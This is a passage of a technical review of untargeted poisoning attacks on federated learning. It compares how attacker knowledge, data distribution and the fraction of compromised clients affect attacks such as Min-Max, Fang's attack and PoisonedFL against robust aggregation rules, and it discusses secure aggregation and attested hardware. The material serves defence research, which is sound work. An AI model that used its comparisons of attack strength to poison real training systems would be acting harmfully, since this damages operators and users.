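An attacker can partly replace simulation with feedback from the real server, as in PoisonedFL and the blind attack by Wei and colleagues. This attacker doesn't need a copy of the server's rule, but can learn whether an update worked only after sending it, and only with access to later versions of the model.

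## Does an attacker who knows more do more damage?

In one sense the answer has to be yes. An attacker who gains information can ignore it, so every attack that was possible before remains possible. Let $\mathcal{A}(K)$ be the set of attacks open to an attacker with knowledge $K$. If $K'$ includes everything in $K$, then

$$\max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(K')}\mathbb{E}[I(a)]\ \ge\ \max_{a\in\mathcal{A}(K)}\mathbb{E}[I(a)]$$

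where $I(a)$ is the impact of attack $a$. This assumes that both attackers have the same capabilities, face the same defence and have enough time to compute their best attack.

The inequality compares the best possible attacks at each level of knowledge, and nobody knows what those are for a neural network. Published attacks use their knowledge to pursue a substitute goal, such as moving the aggregate as far as possible in one round, and many also limit themselves to updates that look honest. These attacks can do less damage than sending noise. Missing knowledge can also change the goal. In *On Evaluating the Poisoning Robustness of Federated Learning under Local Differential Privacy*, an attacker with "local knowledge" doesn't know how many honest clients there are, so it can't estimate the loss of the whole system and uses each client's own loss instead.

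Only experiments can show whether the published attacks that use more knowledge do more damage. The most informative experiments vary only what the attacker knows.

### Varying the updates and the rule separately

Shejwalkar's dissertation comes close to this for seven aggregation rules and three datasets, with 20% of clients compromised. It tests the four attackers described earlier, who differ in whether they can read the honest updates and whether they know the aggregation rule. Attackers who know the rule use Fang and colleagues' attack or the tailored attack of 2021. Attackers who don't know it use A Little Is Enough, Min-Max or Min-Sum. The table gives the impact, in points, of the most damaging attack in each case.

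| Dataset | Rule | Both known | Rule only | Updates only | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | Krum | 43.6 | 43.1 | 30.1 | 30.2 |
| CIFAR10 | Multi-Krum | 36.8 | 35.3 | 30.8 | 31.7 |
| CIFAR10 | Bulyan | 45.6 | 34.6 | 44.5 | 41.1 |
| CIFAR10 | Trimmed mean | 45.8 | 45.0 | 41.6 | 38.7 |
| CIFAR10 | Coordinate-wise median | 40.9 | 39.1 | 39.6 | 39.5 |
| FEMNIST | Krum | 30.0 | 2.9 | 9.8 | 8.0 |
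| FEMNIST | Multi-Krum | 78.8 | 57.1 | 79.5 | 79.5 |
| FEMNIST | Bulyan | 41.0 | 40.5 | 40.0 | 30.4 |
| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 24.3 | 20.1 | 29.7 | 25.2 |
| FEMNIST | Coordinate-wise median | 30.2 | 18.2 | 26.7 | 19.8 |

Seeing the honest clients' updates helped the attacker mainly on FEMNIST. For an attacker who already knew the aggregation rule, it added an average of 9.6 points across the seven rules on FEMNIST, compared with 1.3 points on CIFAR10 and Purchase. The data in the CIFAR10 and Purchase experiments were IID, so the attacker could already estimate the honest updates well from those of the compromised clients.

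Knowing the aggregation rule as well as the updates usually let an attacker do only slightly more damage. The median gain across all 21 combinations of dataset and rule was 2.0 points, but a few gains were very large. On Purchase, the tailored attack had an impact of 89.2 points against Fang-Trmean, a defence that uses the trimmed mean to discard suspicious updates, while the best attack not tailored to the rule reached 18.9.

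In five of the 21 combinations, the attacker who knew neither the rule nor the updates did more damage than the one who knew both. Under the trimmed mean on Purchase, for example, Min-Max with estimated updates had an impact of 26.8 points, compared with 23.4 for the fully informed tailored attack. The informed attacker could also have run Min-Max, so the tailored attack was evidently not its best option.

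Some of these reversals may be due to chance. On CIFAR10 under Multi-Krum, Min-Max had 3.9 points more impact when the attacker had to estimate the honest updates than when it knew them. Shejwalkar attributes this to randomness in the experiments, partly because the two attackers computed their false updates from different gradients. A difference of one or two points in the table is therefore weak evidence either way.

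The attack method often mattered more than the attacker's knowledge. In 18 of the 21 combinations, Fang and colleagues' attack with both kinds of knowledge did less damage than the best rule-agnostic attack with neither. On Purchase under Krum, A Little Is Enough even raised accuracy by 15.8 points, although the attacker could read every honest update. Shejwalkar's explanation is that such a small distortion acts as regularisation, which keeps a model from fitting its training data too closely.

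### When the attacker has to guess

In the same table, Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage with full knowledge of the honest updates than with partial knowledge, when the attacker had to estimate them, in 19 of the 21 combinations. The median gain was only 1.4 points, and the largest was 16.4 points, on FEMNIST under Krum.

If the attacker has to assume a rule, some assumptions are safer than others. Suppose 20 of 100 clients are compromised and honest values in every coordinate follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$. By the earlier calculation, Krum accepts a false update up to about $1.28S$ from the honest average, or $1.28\sigma$ in each coordinate if the attacker spreads the change evenly. The same update would shift the trimmed mean by about $0.36\sigma$, close to the maximum of $0.42\sigma$.

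An attack designed for the trimmed mean does not work against Krum. With partial knowledge, this attack places its values $3\sigma$ to $4\sigma$ from the mean in every coordinate, so the whole update lies $3S$ to $4S$ away and Krum would discard it. This reasoning suggests that an attacker who is unsure which of the two rules the server uses should design the attack for Krum.

Fake clients have no clean data to estimate from, but they can try to reconstruct some. Xie and colleagues tested this on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST with an attacker that did nothing for 40 rounds, then used the shared models from those rounds to generate synthetic training images. The images were fairly good, since a classifier trained only on them misclassified 9.9% of real test images on MNIST and 24.7% on Fashion-MNIST. Each fake client then trained on 50 synthetic images, and the attacker used the resulting local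 models as estimates of the honest clients' models.

The table gives the shared model's final test error on MNIST, so a higher figure means a stronger attack. FLCert is a defence that trains a separate model on each group of clients and combines the models' predictions by vote.

| Defence | Min-Max, synthetic data | Min-Max, honest models | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate-wise median | 4.8% | 8.5% | 86.5% |
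| Trimmed mean | 5.4% | 5.7% | 88.7% |
| FLTrust | 3.7% | 12.6% | 88.7% |
| FLCert | 3.1% | 4.6% | 88.1% |

Knowing the honest models made Min-Max stronger in every row. Xie and colleagues tried two attacks, Min-Max and one by Fang and colleagues, on two datasets, and the honest models gave the higher error in 14 of 16 comparisons. Both exceptions are for Fang and colleagues' attack on Fashion-MNIST, one under FLTrust and the other under FLCert. They may not be real, because on each dataset the published results for honest models are identical under these two defences, which suggests a copying error.

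PoisonedFL did far more damage than either version of Min-Max, although it used neither honest models nor synthetic data. Its advantage comes from pushing in the same direction throughout training, which an attacker with the honest models could also do. The value of having the honest models therefore has to be judged from the two Min-Max columns.

### The 2025 benchmark

Zhang and colleagues made the broadest comparison, running 15 attacks against 17 defences with two datasets, two training procedures and two ways of dividing the data, for a total of 2,040 settings. They trained LeNet-5 on MNIST and ResNet-18, a larger convolutional network, on CIFAR10. All clients took part in every round. The training procedures were FedSGD and FedOpt. As they configured it, FedOpt works like the FedAvg procedure described earlier, with several local epochs per round.

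Eight of the attacks are untargeted and falsify updates. The other seven are targeted, including the label flipping, so we can't use the benchmark to compare untargeted data poisoning with the other attacks. The table gives the accuracy under each untargeted attack, averaged across defences, training procedures and data divisions.

| Attack | Use of honest updates | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|---|
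| No attack | – | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Gaussian noise | None | 66.5% | 50.3% |
| Sign flipping | None | 57.9% | 54.2% |
| A Little Is Enough | Mean and spread | 57.6% | 70.1% |
| Inner product manipulation | Mean | 56.4% | 65.5% |
| Fang and colleagues | Estimated from compromised clients | 60.9% | 50.5% |
| Min-Max | Mean and distances | 60.3% | 65.7% |
| Min-Sum | Mean and distances | 57.3% | 65.7% |
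| Mimic | Copy of one update | 93.7% | 65.5% |

On CIFAR10, random noise did the most damage, while A Little Is Enough, whose attacker sees every honest update, lowered accuracy by only about one point. On MNIST, inner product manipulation was the strongest attack and noise was the second weakest, though six of the eight attacks were within five points of one another.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that noise is hard to recognise late in training because the distribution of honest updates approaches a normal one. They also note that noise can severely disturb defences that look for outliers without a robust statistic. The second explanation seems more convincing, since noise with a large variance stands out by its length even if its distribution has the same shape as that of honest updates.

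### Why this doesn't contradict the logic

The averages describe an attacker who uses one attack against every defence. An attacker who knows the defence can choose a different attack for each. If $A_{a,r}$ is the accuracy under attack $a$ and rule $r$, and there are $R$ rules, then

$$\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\min_a A_{a,r}\ \le\ \min_a\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R}A_{a,r}$$

The left side is the average accuracy that remains when the attacker picks the best attack for each rule. The right side is the average when the attacker uses the best single attack against every rule. A table of averages can show only the right side. Noise could reach its CIFAR10 average by reducing the model to guessing for a third of the rules and doing nothing for the others, which would make it useless against most servers.

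Zhang and colleagues' results show how much more damage an attacker could do by choosing a different attack for each setting. They report averages for eight settings, one for each combination of dataset, training procedure and data division. Fang and colleagues' attack was the most damaging single attack across all eight, leaving a mean accuracy of 55.7%. Picking the most damaging attack in each setting would have left 42.8%, even without matching the attack to the defence. This figure uses hindsight, so it overstates what a real attacker could achieve.

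The damage also depends on an attack's settings. For A Little Is Enough, Zhang and colleagues calculated $z$, the size of the shift, from the formula given earlier. The attacker used its knowledge of the honest updates to choose a shift that would pass unnoticed, but that shift had almost no effect on CIFAR10. Zhang and colleagues blame the small values of $z$ and conclude that it needs manual tuning. Baruch and colleagues had themselves used a larger value than the formula gives.

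It is also unclear how far Fang and colleagues' attack was tailored to each defence. Zhang and colleagues describe only the version for Krum, attribute its success to evading Krum, and trace its long running time to repeated runs of Krum. This suggests that they used the Krum version throughout, though they leave the exact configurations to their code. If so, the attacker knew the server's rule only when it was Krum, and assumed the wrong rule in the other tests. Xie and colleagues instead used the Krum version against Multi-Krum and the trimmed-mean version against everything else.

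Using more knowledge also takes more time. Zhang and colleagues measured Fang and colleagues' attack on MNIST and found that it took 97 times as long as normal training. An attacker who has to send an update before the round ends may not have time to use everything they know.

### IID and non-IID data

The averages also combine results on IID and non-IID data, on which the attacks behave very differently. The next table gives the accuracy lost under FedSGD, in percentage points, compared with attack-free training on the same data. Zhang and colleagues divided the non-IID data with a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

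| Attack | MNIST, IID | MNIST, non-IID | CIFAR10, IID | CIFAR10, non-IID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 38.9 | 27.5 | 22.6 | 20.2 |
| Sign flipping | 45.4 | 51.4 | 16.9 | 18.1 |
| A Little Is Enough | 8.2 | 62.1 | 0.3 | 5.3 |
| Inner product manipulation | 29.6 | 51.6 | 5.2 | 7.7 |
| Fang and colleagues | 29.3 | 47.8 | 21.4 | 33.9 |
| Min-Max | 9.7 | 66.1 | 7.6 | 13.1 |
| Min-Sum | 9.0 | 67.7 | 7.9 | 12.4 |
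| Mimic | 1.0 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 6.5 |

With IID data, the two attacks that ignore the honest updates did the most damage on MNIST, and noise did the most on CIFAR10. With non-IID data, the three attacks that keep malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones became the strongest on MNIST. Knowing the honest updates therefore helps an attacker most when those updates differ widely, which is also when Shejwalkar's attackers gained most from reading them.

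The same three attacks were weaker on CIFAR10 when clients trained for several local epochs per round. With non-IID data, accuracy under Min-Max was 49.9% in FedSGD and 71.7% in FedOpt. Zhang and colleagues report a similar tendency across the untargeted attacks and attribute it to FedSGD's more frequent aggregation, which lets harmful deviations accumulate. But on non-IID MNIST, Min-Max still reduced accuracy to 35.2% in FedOpt, and Min-Sum reduced it to 24.5%.

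### How the defences did

The next table gives each defence's mean accuracy in the benchmark. These figures are consistent with the attack averages only if they also include the run without an attack, so they slightly overstate every defence's accuracy under attack. SignGuard drops updates of unusual length, then groups the rest by the signs of their entries.

| Defence | MNIST | CIFAR10 |
|---|---|---|
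| FLTrust | 92.0% | 72.0% |
| DnC | 83.3% | 69.8% |
| Norm bounding | 77.9% | 65.4% |
| FLAME | 76.6% | 67.4% |
| SignGuard | 74.2% | 65.6% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 72.5% | 68.8% |
| Centred clipping | 66.8% | 61.9% |
| Average | 62.4% | 57.2% |
| RFA | 59.5% | 66.8% |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1% | 61.8% |
| Krum | 58.4% | 60.2% |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2% | 64.6% |
| Bulyan | 56.4% | 63.0% |
| Bucketing with Krum | 38.5% | 41.1% |

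The remaining four defences target backdoors and other data poisoning. They averaged between 66% and 74% on MNIST. On CIFAR10, three of them did worse than the plain average, and the fourth, FoolsGold, failed to run.

On MNIST, six of the robust rules did worse than no defence. Non-IID data caused much of the problem. Only FLTrust kept an average accuracy of about 80% on them, while the next best, DnC and norm bounding, averaged about 66%.

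Zhang and colleagues also varied the fraction of compromised clients on MNIST for a few attacks and defences. As that fraction rose from 10% to 48%, mean accuracy fell by 15 points under noise, 35 under sign flipping and 31 under Fang and colleagues' attack. Accuracy fell by about 35 points with Krum and 20 with FLAME, but by about one with FLTrust and DnC.

FLTrust ranks first partly because it uses a small clean dataset on the server, which the other leading defences don't need. Also, none of the eight attacks was designed against it. PoisonedFL, which is not in the benchmark, defeated FLTrust in Xie and colleagues' tests, so a defence that ranks first against one set of attacks may fail badly against another.

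### Ranking search results

Most of these comparisons use image classifiers, but Wang and Zuccon (2023) studied systems that learn to rank search results from users' clicks in *An Analysis of Untargeted Poisoning Attack and Defense Methods*. Ten clients, one to four of them compromised, each issued five queries per round and trained a shared ranking model on simulated clicks. Wang and Zuccon measured the quality of the top ten results with nDCG, a score that rewards placing relevant documents near the top. They used four public datasets with between 1,700 and about 33,000 queries.

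The data poisoning attacker needs no information about other clients. It clicks most often on the least relevant documents and least often on the most relevant ones. This simple attack did more damage than A Little Is Enough in every setting except one, on a single dataset with perfectly reliable clicks and 40% of clients compromised.

The small number of clients probably explains much of this. The attacker estimated the honest spread from the compromised clients' updates, and a single update has a standard deviation of zero, so with one compromised client the formula returns that client's honest update and there is no attack. With two out of ten, the version of the formula that divides by the number of honest clients gives $z=0$, which also means no shift. With four out of ten, $z$ is about 0.43, so the attack does shift the update, and this is the fraction at which Wang and Zuccon found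 their exception.

Wang and Zuccon also ran Fang and colleagues' attack with full and partial knowledge. Earlier work had found the attack consistently stronger with full knowledge. In the ranking system under Krum, full knowledge made the attack stronger when 10% or 20% of clients were compromised, but the gap shrank at 30% and 40%. This fits the error formula for the attacker's estimate of the honest average, which gives $1.05\sigma$ with one compromised client out of ten and $0.65\sigma$ with four. An attacker with many clients already has most of the information that reading the honest updates would provide. With full knowledge, the attack did more damage than false clicks when the server used Krum.

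Wang's later thesis, *Effective and secure federated online learning to rank*, covers the same attacks and leaves rankers built on pretrained language models to future work.

The damage also depended on how honest users clicked. Wang and Zuccon simulated careful users, who click on every relevant document, and less careful ones, whose clicks are noisy. When honest users clicked noisily, false clicks from 20% of clients were enough to damage the ranking noticeably, but the attacker needed more clients when honest users clicked carefully. Wang and Zuccon explain that careful clicks make honest updates more alike, so a false update is easier to detect.

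## Which of these attackers are realistic in deployed systems?

Most of the experiments described so far gave the attacker at least 20% of the clients. Shejwalkar and colleagues argue that no attacker could control that share of the clients in a large deployed system, and that untargeted poisoning does little harm at the shares an attacker could control. If their limits of 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning are right, the operator of a large system can disregard much of the damage reported above.

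### The cost of controlling clients

Gboard has about a billion installations, so an attacker with 25% of its clients would control 250 million Android phones. Shejwalkar and colleagues consider three ways to assemble a network of compromised phones. The attacker can buy phones for about $25 each and root them (remove the operating system's restrictions), pay for access to an existing network of hijacked devices, or build a new one by compromising a popular app or software library. The attacker must also evade anti-malware services and SafetyNet, an Android service that lets an app check whether a device has been tampered with. This requires engineers who can reverse-engineer the training code and update the malicious version whenever the original changes.

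A team with that much control over phones would make more money by stealing login details or committing bank fraud than by making a keyboard's suggestions slightly worse. An insider at the app's maker might reach 10% of clients or more, but Shejwalkar and colleagues point out that such a person could probably control the server too, and so wouldn't need to go through the clients.

These costs mostly concern model poisoning, and the paper gives no comparable estimate for data poisoning. Both limits come from surveys and from expert discussions at a Google workshop in 2020, and two of the paper's four authors worked at Google. Google's engineers are well placed to judge the cost of attacking their systems, but the limits are still expert judgements that outsiders can't check against measurements.

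The limits are also percentages, but the cost depends on the number of devices. The table shows what the phones alone would cost at $25 each.

| Compromised fraction | 1 billion clients | 10,000 clients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $2.5 million | $25 |
| 0.1% | $25 million | $250 |
| 1% | $250 million | $2,500 |
| 20% | $5 billion | $50,000 |

The argument is convincing for a cross-device system as large as Gboard, where the phones alone would cost billions if an attacker wanted to control 20% of clients. It is weaker for a cross-device system with 10,000 clients, where phones for the same share would cost about as much as a car.

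### The large-scale experiments

Shejwalkar and colleagues tested both kinds of attacker with many more clients than earlier studies, which typically used 50 to 100 and selected all of them in every round.

| Dataset | Clients | Selected per round | Rounds | Model | 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 34,000 | 50 | 500 | LeNet | 3.4 |
| CIFAR10 | 1,000 | 25 | 1,000 | VGG9, a convolutional network | 0.1 |
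| Purchase | 5,000 | 25 | 500 | Small fully connected network | 0.5 |

FEMNIST has only 3,400 writers, so each writer's data was divided into ten non-IID parts. The experiments tested plain averaging, norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean against label flipping, PGA and three earlier model poisoning attacks.

In the last column, only FEMNIST has enough clients for 0.01% of them to be at least one client. A single compromised client would be 0.1% of the CIFAR10 population and 0.02% of the Purchase population. The paper still gives results at 0.01% for all three datasets, without explaining how the simulation worked. The number of compromised clients can't have been rounded down to zero for CIFAR10 and Purchase, because the attack lowered accuracy on both. Each selected client may have counted as compromised with a probability of 0.0001, which would give the right frequency without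 a fixed set of compromised clients.

At these fractions the attacker rarely takes part in training. If the compromised fraction is $\alpha$ and the server draws $n$ clients in each of $T$ rounds from a large population, the expected number of rounds with at least one compromised client is

$$T\,\big(1-(1-\alpha)^n\big)$$

The next table applies this to 500 rounds. The last column uses 5,000 clients per round, which Shejwalkar and colleagues give as the upper end for production systems.

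| Compromised fraction | Affected rounds, $n=50$ | Average wait for the first, $n=50$ | Affected rounds, $n=5{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 2.5 | 200 rounds | 197 |
| 0.1% | 24 | 20 rounds | 497 |
| 1% | 198 | 2.5 rounds | 500 |

With $n=50$ and 0.01% of clients compromised, there is also an 8% chance that the server never selects a compromised client, so results will vary a lot from run to run.

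### Losses under plain averaging

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of the losses on FEMNIST. The table shows the shared model's accuracy under plain averaging. The results section gives only approximate losses for FEMNIST, and the attacked accuracies in the second row are calculated from them.

| Dataset and source of the figures | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% | Model poisoning, 0.01% |
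|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST, introduction | 83.4% | 81.4% | 73.4% |
| FEMNIST, results section | 82.3% | about 77% | about 80% |
| CIFAR10, introduction | 86.6% | 85.1% | 82.9% |
| Purchase, introduction | 85.4% | 85.3% | 76.4% |

Shejwalkar and colleagues say in their introduction that model poisoning lowers accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points and data poisoning by two, but their results section gives about two points for model poisoning and about five for data poisoning. The introduction has the same figures in the version accepted for the 2022 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They conclude that plain averaging is highly robust in practice, which is hard to reconcile with losses of nine and ten points on two of the three datasets. On FEMNIST, three or four compromised clients out of 34,000 would have caused the ten-point loss.

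Both sets of figures may understate the harm. Against plain averaging, the attacker multiplies the false update by a huge number, and Shejwalkar and colleagues note that the model stops learning as soon as the server selects one compromised client. Attack impact, however, compares the best accuracy reached in any round. The server takes 200 rounds on average to select a compromised client, so the model can become fairly accurate before the first false update ruins it, and attack impact includes only the improvement the model would have made afterwards. If a single false update is always enough, about 92% of FEMNIST runs with 0.01% of clients compromised would end with a useless model.

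An operator would notice such a collapse and could restore an earlier version of the model, so the low impact does describe the model a careful operator could recover. But training would have to restart under the same threat. With 5,000 clients per round, the first compromised client would appear after two or three rounds on average, before training had produced much to recover. The protection sampling gives plain averaging therefore depends on having few clients per round as well as a small fraction of compromised clients.

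### Losses under robust rules

The results for norm bounding, Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean support the argument much better. Within the proposed limits, no attack lowered accuracy by more than one point on any dataset, and even with 1% of clients compromised, the loss stayed below one point in most settings. Norm bounding did as well as the rules that need more computation. With 10% of clients compromised, it lost less accuracy on FEMNIST than the trimmed mean did.

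Shejwalkar and colleagues also tested whether damage builds up slowly. They trained for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% of clients compromised and used the strongest model poisoning attack against each aggregation rule. Accuracy continued to rise under Multi-Krum and the trimmed mean, and fell by less than five points under norm bounding.

A rough calculation shows why the damage stayed small. With 50 clients per round, the server would select a compromised client about 250 times in 5,000 rounds. Under norm bounding with threshold $\tau$ and a server learning rate of 1, each selection moves the model by at most $\tau/50$. Even if all the false updates pointed in the same direction, they would move the model by at most $5\tau$ in total, and the honest clients could correct the error in every round. The test predates PoisonedFL, but even a constant direction would give the attacker little influence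 at this compromised fraction.

### Fake clients and smaller systems

The limits depend on the operator being able to keep fake clients out. Shejwalkar and colleagues say that a provider facing millions of fake accounts should improve its checks on devices before deploying federated learning. This advice is reasonable, but it means the conclusion applies only to operators who have followed it.

*Fake or Compromised?* describes a split in the literature between attackers who take over less than 1% of real clients and attackers who add more than 10% fake ones. Fake clients are cheaper, and the emulators that run them give the attacker full control. The paper accepts, citing Shejwalkar and colleagues, that Gboard and Siri can keep out large numbers of fake clients, but warns that apps built on third-party code may not. It also considers cameras and routers, where an attacker can buy access to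 hijacked devices. In its hybrid attack, the attacker compromises a few real clients, trains an image generator on their data, and uses the generated images to make many fake clients more effective. This gives the attacker both a large share of the clients and realistic data for estimating honest updates.

If a project let anyone on the internet help train a language model, its operator would know little about the participating computers, and no phone maker could vouch for them. The price of joining would determine the realistic fraction of compromised participants, and the limits derived from phones would not apply.

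Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, agree that earlier work exaggerated the threat, but they consider it practical for an attacker to control 1 to 10% of clients. That is at least 100 times the limit of 0.01% for model poisoning. Their support for this range is no firmer than the support for the lower limit, since they cite two papers that propose backdoor attacks. They also simulate only 100 clients, so a single malicious client is already 1%.

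Their objections to other assumptions are stronger. They reject attacks that require honest clients' current updates, because an attacker would have to wait for the slowest client before computing a false update and might miss the deadline. They also object to experiments that put a fixed number of compromised clients in every round. If the server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker needs to control about 70 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into a round.

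Chen and colleagues put the chance of attacking in five consecutive rounds at 0.001%, which is correct for one client with a 10% chance of selection in each round. But an attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients has at least one selected in 67% of rounds, and has about a 13% chance of this happening in five consecutive rounds. Their published results cover only backdoor attacks, so the finding that idealised experiments overstate the risk does not yet extend to untargeted attacks.

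Mouri and colleagues tested untargeted attacks in this intermediate range, with 10,000 clients of which the server sampled 1% per round. On Purchase with SignGuard, XFED's impact was 22.5 points when 5% of clients were compromised and 73.2 points at 20%. Even 5% is far beyond what Shejwalkar and colleagues consider possible for an app with attested phones. If the app accepts emulators, an attacker would need about 500 fake clients to reach 5%.

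Many researchers still use the larger fractions. Khan and colleagues use 20% because it is a common benchmark, as does *Not All Edges are Equally Robust* (2025), which assumes that the attacker can't see honest updates. *Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) allows anything below half. Such fractions help find the point at which a defence fails, but they do not establish how likely an attack is.

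### Banks and hospitals

Percentage limits on compromised clients make little sense in cross-silo systems. If ten hospitals train a model together, each compromised hospital is 10% of the clients. The operator therefore has to judge how likely it is that an attacker controls even one participant.

Shejwalkar and colleagues consider model poisoning impractical when the participants are organisations such as banks. They argue that an organisation that cheated would risk breaching the contract it had signed. Professionals maintain the participants' software, and a hacker would have to stay inside a participant's systems for a long time and risk prosecution. Shejwalkar and colleagues contrast this with large data breaches, which they describe as brief and able only to steal information.

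The paper's case has gaps. Its evidence on breaches is three news reports of stolen passwords, which do not show what an intruder who wanted to alter software could do. Contracts deter cheating only if someone can detect it, yet the same paper argues that untargeted attacks are dangerous because a loss of a few points of accuracy can go unnoticed. An employee who already has access would not need to break in. These objections don't show that an attack is likely, but they make it unsafe to exclude the case of one compromised participant from a test.

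Shejwalkar and colleagues tested data poisoning where each organisation, or silo, trains on data from many users, some of whom supply poisoned data. They either concentrated the compromised users in a few silos or spread them evenly. Houmansadr's slides on this work, *On the True Risks of Poisoning Attacks on Federated Learning*, specify 50 silos and the FEMNIST and CIFAR10 datasets. The attacks had no impact even under plain averaging, and the slides extend this result to a compromise rate of 10%.

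This result is plausible when the compromised users are concentrated in a few silos. If they make up 10% of all users, they fill five of the 50 silos, and the other 45 outweigh them as long as every silo has the same weight. But each compromised user in these tests held 100 times as much data as an honest one. If the server weighted silos by how much data they have, as Chen and colleagues define FedAvg, the five poisoned silos would receive 92% of the weight.

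The explanation for evenly spread users is less convincing. Shejwalkar and colleagues attribute the lack of impact to the many honest users in each silo. If compromised users supply 100 times as much data, however, 1% of users would account for half of a silo's training examples:

$$\frac{1\times 100}{1\times 100 + 99\times 1}\approx 0.50$$

If attackers made up 0.1% of users, their share would be 9%, and the explanation for this is reasonable. In practice, a bank or hospital could remove such large contributions.

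### When the server can't see individual updates

The robust rules that did well in the large-scale tests need to examine each client's update. Some deployed systems prevent this because an update can reveal information about the client's data. With secure aggregation, the server can recover only the sum of the updates.

In the basic method, every pair of clients $i<j$ agrees on a random vector $r_{ij}$. One adds it to its update and the other subtracts it, so client $i$ sends

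$$y_i = u_i + \sum_{j>i} r_{ij} - \sum_{j<i} r_{ji}$$

Each $y_i$ looks random, but the random vectors cancel in the sum, so $\sum_i y_i=\sum_i u_i$. The full protocol also handles clients that drop out midway.

A server that knows only the sum of the updates can compute the plain average but not the median, the trimmed mean or Krum. Norm bounding is still possible if each device shortens its own update before masking it, but this restricts only a data poisoning attacker, as a cap on dataset size does. To enforce the limit against model poisoning, the operator would need either cryptographic proofs from clients that their updates are short enough or secure hardware that checks them. Without such a check, a false update can do as much damage as under plain averaging, where even 0.01% of compromised clients lowered accuracy on FEMNIST by ten points, by the introduction's figures.

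According to *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), Google's previous system for Gboard combined secure aggregation with differential privacy, which adds noise so that the model reveals little about any one person. Differentially private training normally clips every client's contribution, so it includes a form of norm bounding. For some Gboard models, a device could contribute only once in a set period, such as 144 hours. If the server enforces this limit, it also restricts how often a compromised phone can act.

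It is harder to tell what other operators use. Chen and colleagues list 14 federated learning platforms, nine of them from industry. Only four of the nine offer secure aggregation, and only three of the 14 include robust rules such as Krum or Bulyan. But several of the 14 are research simulators, and Google's entry, TensorFlow Federated, is listed without secure aggregation even though Gboard used secure aggregation. The list is therefore a better guide to the available software than to the systems in operation. It is consistent, though, with Shejwalkar and colleagues' statement that all the applications they knew of used plain averaging.

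### Training in attested hardware

Google has since changed Gboard's training in a way that rules out much of the earlier threat model. The new system relies on trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that keep data secret from the machine's owner. They also support remote attestation, which means that the hardware can prove to an outside party which program it is running. In *Federated Learning in Practice* (2024), Google researchers presented this approach as a plan, and Daly and colleagues report that it is now in production. It works as follows:

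1. A phone obtains an encryption key from a key service that runs in protected hardware, and checks the service's software against a public log.
2. The phone encrypts its training data and attaches a policy that lists the programs allowed to process it.
3. The key service releases the decryption key only to protected hardware that runs one of those programs.
4. The program trains the model on the server and releases only results that meet the privacy guarantee.

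Phones now send encrypted training data instead of gradients. Daly and colleagues present the change as improving privacy, speed and accuracy, but it also limits poisoning. The attested program computes every gradient itself, so a compromised phone can't send a false update. The phone doesn't receive the model during training, and the server collects all the data before training begins. An attacker who controls phones can therefore carry out only no-box, offline data poisoning, one of the two combinations that Shejwalkar and colleagues kept in their grid.

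The hardware proves which program processed the data, but it can't prove that a person typed the text the phone uploaded, so a rooted phone or a fake client could still supply false data. The operator can limit the harm better, though, because the program could cap each phone's contribution or apply a robust rule to individual gradients without revealing them to Google's staff. This would remove the conflict between privacy and filtering. In the new system, every device's data also takes part in training equally often.

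These protections depend on the hardware, and Daly and colleagues acknowledge that current trusted execution environments have known weaknesses. Meta's Papaya system uses the technology differently. As Daly and colleagues describe it, phones still compute gradients and protected hardware on the server combines them, so an attacker who controls a phone can still send a false update.

Intel's OpenFL framework can place the protected hardware with the participants instead. The server then checks which code a hospital or bank ran before it accepts the update, which is meant to prevent model poisoning. *Enabling Trustworthy Federated Learning via Remote Attestation for Mitigating Byzantine Threats* (2025) proposes a similar approach. The computing overhead appears manageable, since *A performance analysis of VM-based Trusted Execution Environments for Confidential Federated Learning* (Casella,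 2025) measured an overhead of at most 1.5 times across three datasets and two models. A hospital that runs attested code on falsified records would still pass the check, so a consortium that adopts this protection should still plan for data poisoning by at least one member.

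## How should a defence be tested so that the result is fair?

Operators that can't run training in attested hardware depend on the aggregation rule to withstand false updates, and they have to choose that rule based on published tests. Many of those tests are misleading. Khan and colleagues surveyed 50 papers on defences from leading venues and found six recurring problems in the papers' experiments.

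| Problem | How common | Why it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Easy datasets | About 30% used only MNIST | An easy task can hide a weak defence |
| IID data | About 50% | Honest updates lie close together, so false ones stand out |
| Slow training | About 40% used FedSGD | More rounds give the attacker more time |
| Small systems | Only 24% tested a cross-device system | Small tests ignore the cost of controlling many clients |
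| Simple attacks | About 40% | Random noise or flipped labels may do far less damage than the best attack |
| Overall accuracy only | Only 4% reported accuracy per client | An average hides the clients that lose most |

Making a test fairer can make a defence look better or worse. A defence usually looks worse when researchers replace MNIST, IID data or simple attacks, but better when they replace FedSGD with FedAvg or move to a cross-device system in which the attacker can compromise only a small fraction of the clients.

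### Three defences tested again

Khan and colleagues repeated the tests of three defences that work at different stages. The trimmed mean filters values as the server combines them. FLDetector tries to identify compromised clients and remove them during training. FedRecover repairs the model after an attack. Its server stores every update during training. Once it has identified the compromised clients, it retrains the model without them, mostly from estimates of what the honest clients would have sent. In the tests, the attacker usually controlled 20% of clients, knew the aggregation rule and saw every honest update.

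| Defence | Change in the test | Result before | Result after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | From MNIST to CIFAR10 | Loses under 1% | Loses about 50% |
| Trimmed mean | From IID to very uneven Fashion-MNIST | 89% falls to 84% | 86% falls to 59% |
| Trimmed mean | From Fang and colleagues' attack to the 2021 attack, on the same uneven data | 86% falls to 59% | 86% falls to 51% |
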